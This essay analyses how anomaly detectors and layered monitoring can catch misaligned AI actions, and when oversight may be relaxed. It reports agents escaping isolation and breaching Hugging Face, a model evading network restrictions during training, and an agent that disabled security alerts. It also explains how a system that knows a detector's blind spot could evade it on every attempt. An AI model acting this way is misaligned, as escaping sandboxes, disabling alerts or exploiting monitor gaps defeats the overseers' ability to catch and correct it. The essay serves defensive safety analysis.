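A company could instead have an automated reviewer screen the detector's flags before people see them. If this reviewer dismissed 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real cases, people would see about 100 flags a day, with an expected 0.81 harmful actions among them. But they would then be trusting the automated reviewer as well as the detector.

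These figures make the detector look worse than it is, because nobody could read all 10 million actions. Suppose the company can review 100 actions a day. If it picks them at random from all the actions, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the harmful one. If it picks them at random from the 100,000 flagged actions, the chance is about 1 in 1,100, which is 90 times higher. So even a fairly crude detector is worth using to decide which actions people review first.

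Ending all other review requires stronger evidence. The company would need to know what kinds of harmful action the detector misses, which it can't learn from flagged actions alone. If the detector missed a harmful action, nobody would find out before the damage showed, and the record of unflagged actions would look clean because nobody had examined them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions would reveal misses only if they were frequent enough to appear in the sample.

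### Twenty attempts

If a system makes 20 attempts at something harmful, and the detector has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require about a 99.5 per cent chance of catching each attempt.

Whether this matters depends on what people do after the detector first catches an attempt. If they block the action but let the system keep running, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one attempt gets through. If they shut the system down, an attempt succeeds only if the detector misses the first one, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. Shutting the system down is therefore much safer, provided that reviewers recognise the real flag among the false ones before the next attempt.

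All of this assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. Suppose instead that there are ways to carry out the harmful act that the detector always catches, nine in all, and a tenth that it never catches. If systems choose among the ten at random, the detector still catches 90 per cent of attempts. But a system that picks one way at random and uses it every time has a 10 per cent chance of evading detection on all 20 attempts, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ if the chances were independent. A system with information about the blind spot would use the tenth way every time and never be caught. Many copies of one model might also make the same choice, since they have the same weights.

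A second detector helps only if it catches attempts that the first one misses. Two independent detectors that each miss 10 per cent of attempts would both miss only 1 per cent, but if they miss the same attempts, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Johnston and colleagues concluded that most of their activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. In several combinations of model, task and layer, these detectors did no better than chance while attribution-based detectors did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. A company that already has an activation-based detector would probably gain more from adding one that uses a different signal than from adding another based on activations.

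### Acting without review where people can undo mistakes

A programming agent might work on a copy of a company's code, which the company can restore if something goes wrong. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a day, of which ten are bad, and a detector catches seven of the ten. If each of the other three takes an hour to fix, people would spend three hours a day fixing them. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and five minutes per review, they would also spend about eight hours a day checking false alarms. Reviewing every change would take more than 800 hours a day.

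For this decision, the detector can fail in the worst case as long as the mistakes it misses cost less than reviewing everything would. People can check this by counting the mistakes they later have to undo, and they can use those mistakes to improve the detector. Johnston and colleagues compare this process to their tests on whole batches of cases. Their harder tests, in which the detector learns only from trusted cases, are closer to having to catch a new kind of bad behaviour the first time it happens.

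OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, monitored longer stretches of its work, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI could learn from these failures because the model had few users and the company could still withdraw it.

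The detector can't show whether a mistake is reversible. A backup that the company overwrites after 30 days is useful only if someone notices the problem before then, and nobody can make a leaked secret private again. Some actions are easy to reverse but make other mistakes harder to notice. In an example from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Anyone could switch the alerts back on, but until someone did, they would not warn people of more serious problems.

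An error about the detector here leaves people with more damage to repair than they expected, but they take a much greater risk than they intended if they misjudge what they can undo.

### Giving up the power to intervene

People might give up this power deliberately, for example by letting a system control the computers it runs on and decide when to retrain itself. They might also lose it gradually. If a hospital or power grid comes to depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off, Christiano's first exception applies all the time.

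A detector is of little use after that, because people can't act on its flags or correct a mistake. All the evidence would have to exist beforehand and cover every betrayal the system might attempt for as long as it ran, including in situations nobody had anticipated. It would also have to hold for any later version the system trained. A long record without alarms can't provide this, since a patient schemer would produce the same record, and clean samples only put an upper bound on the failure rate. Even a perfect anomaly detector would miss harm that a model causes while working as usual.

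OpenAI has been tightening oversight. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from OpenAI's research models within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project building its own off switch. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

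### How developers use internal evidence today

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases to set out its reasons for trusting a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of development in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

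According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, alerts someone on call, and automatically pauses the training run before it does harm. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The recommendations that The Indian Express reports cover matters such as training data, isolation, record-keeping and alerts, but none tests whether a model produced an output by its normal mechanism. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought that fully implementing the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice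 but might still not be enough.

OpenAI's monitoring makes clearer use of evidence from inside the model. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was using classifiers to inspect a model's activations at every token it generated. Staff were expected to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the whole monitoring system added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

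OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers of monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes how they work:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's activations.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
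4. In sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms because a model checks the flags first. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer. A single misaligned action that the probes missed would have a 1 in 20 chance of being checked further. If they missed 20, the chance that at least one would be checked is about 64 per cent. The sample is therefore better at revealing repeated failures by the probes than at stopping a single misaligned action.

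OpenAI uses the probes to excuse only some of its models from further checks. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex go straight to the second layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. OpenAI had earlier described frontier training runs and internal deployments as its highest-risk work.

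The probes also differ from the detector ARC has in mind. As these reports describe them, they check for concerning patterns rather than departures from a model's normal processing. OpenAI has not yet shown that they would catch a kind of betrayal nobody had thought to look for, which is the hope for anomaly detection.

The monitoring system has had some success. OpenAI replayed the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that first escape. Diario TI notes that this was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also improved the monitors after learning what the agents did. The September escape is better evidence. The monitors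 detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the activation probes contributed, and both alerts were valuable because people could still step in.

OpenAI relies mainly on behaviour to decide whether a model is aligned. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI wants the auditors' findings to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It also warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so any decision to relax oversight may have to be made again for each new model.

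Other developers use activations to detect misuse by people. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes that need little compute screen conversations and a language model checks the ones they flag. Anthropic's system targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's targets help with cyberattacks. Neither system addresses misalignment, including the possibility that training could teach a model to evade the probes.

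Auditors can also use a model's internals to decide what to investigate. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* discusses NLA, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions include invented details, but themes that recur across them are more trustworthy. According to the overview, the tool is good enough for pre-deployment audits if auditors treat its output as hypotheses and check them in other ways.

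### What partial evidence is worth

Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be useful when the stakes are low, but that it needs better detectors and better tests before anyone uses it when the stakes are high. Their position fits decisions where mistakes can be reversed. For review of flagged actions, it supports using a detector to set priorities, and ending other checks only where a missed case would do little harm. It rules out giving up the power to intervene. They also found that detectors did worse on the more capable of their two models. Two models can't establish a trend, but if there is one, detectors would become less reliable as people came to depend on them more.

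Christiano puts the chance that existing methods will eventually break down at 20 to 30 per cent. A breakdown would mean that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He doesn't think existing systems will take over, and he thinks developers could push current methods much harder than they do.

This also leads him to one of the main arguments against working on something like ARC's project. In the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover, so more effort on those methods might do more good than a backup. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that existing methods offer much to build on, arguing that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning and that research on monitoring and control is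 immature. If the commenter is right, a backup is more urgent, but ARC's project is no more likely to work.

Christiano's estimate is therefore a reason to look for explanations, but not to check models less in the meantime. A working method might help reviewers with flagged actions, but he mainly wants to use explanations to train models that behave well in new situations. That could eventually affect how much power people need to keep, but he thinks ARC is unlikely to succeed, so nobody should plan on having the method.

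OpenAI treats evidence from a model's internals as part of a larger set of protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that using several layers makes the company less dependent on any one of them, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. During research, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it relies heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. For wide public use, the balance shifts toward alignment. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. The essay argues that monitoring is already failing because Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models.

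Adding layers of protection helps more when each layer can prevent the harm on its own. If isolation, alignment and monitoring could each do so, and each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail one time in 1,000. In OpenAI's monitoring system, however, the later layers mostly receive what the earlier ones pass on. If three such layers each passed on 90 per cent of the real cases that reached them, only about 73 per cent would reach a person. The later layers reduce false alarms, but they can't recover most of what the first one misses.

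Layered protection makes sense for the first two decisions, because a detector can direct people's attention while random checks and isolation limit the damage from its mistakes. Layered protection does not support giving up the power to intervene, since monitoring is useful only if someone can respond to an alert.

A stricter position is that people should understand a model much better before they relax any oversight. Christiano offers a premise for this position when he says that because we don't understand why a neural network works, we don't know which changes in its inputs might make it stop working. This demand seems excessive when mistakes are reversible. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects and stop the treatment. People can use a programming agent in much the same way as long as they keep backups and can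 switch it off, although an agent, unlike aspirin, may behave differently when its situation looks like a test.

The demand for full understanding is also too strict when a detector is used to choose which actions to review, since it can improve on random selection even if nobody understands the model. The demand is much more reasonable when people propose to stop all other review in a setting where one missed action could be disastrous, and it is strongest when they propose to give up the power to intervene. Even then, understanding how the model works would not be enough, because people would also need good reason to think its goals would remain acceptable to them.
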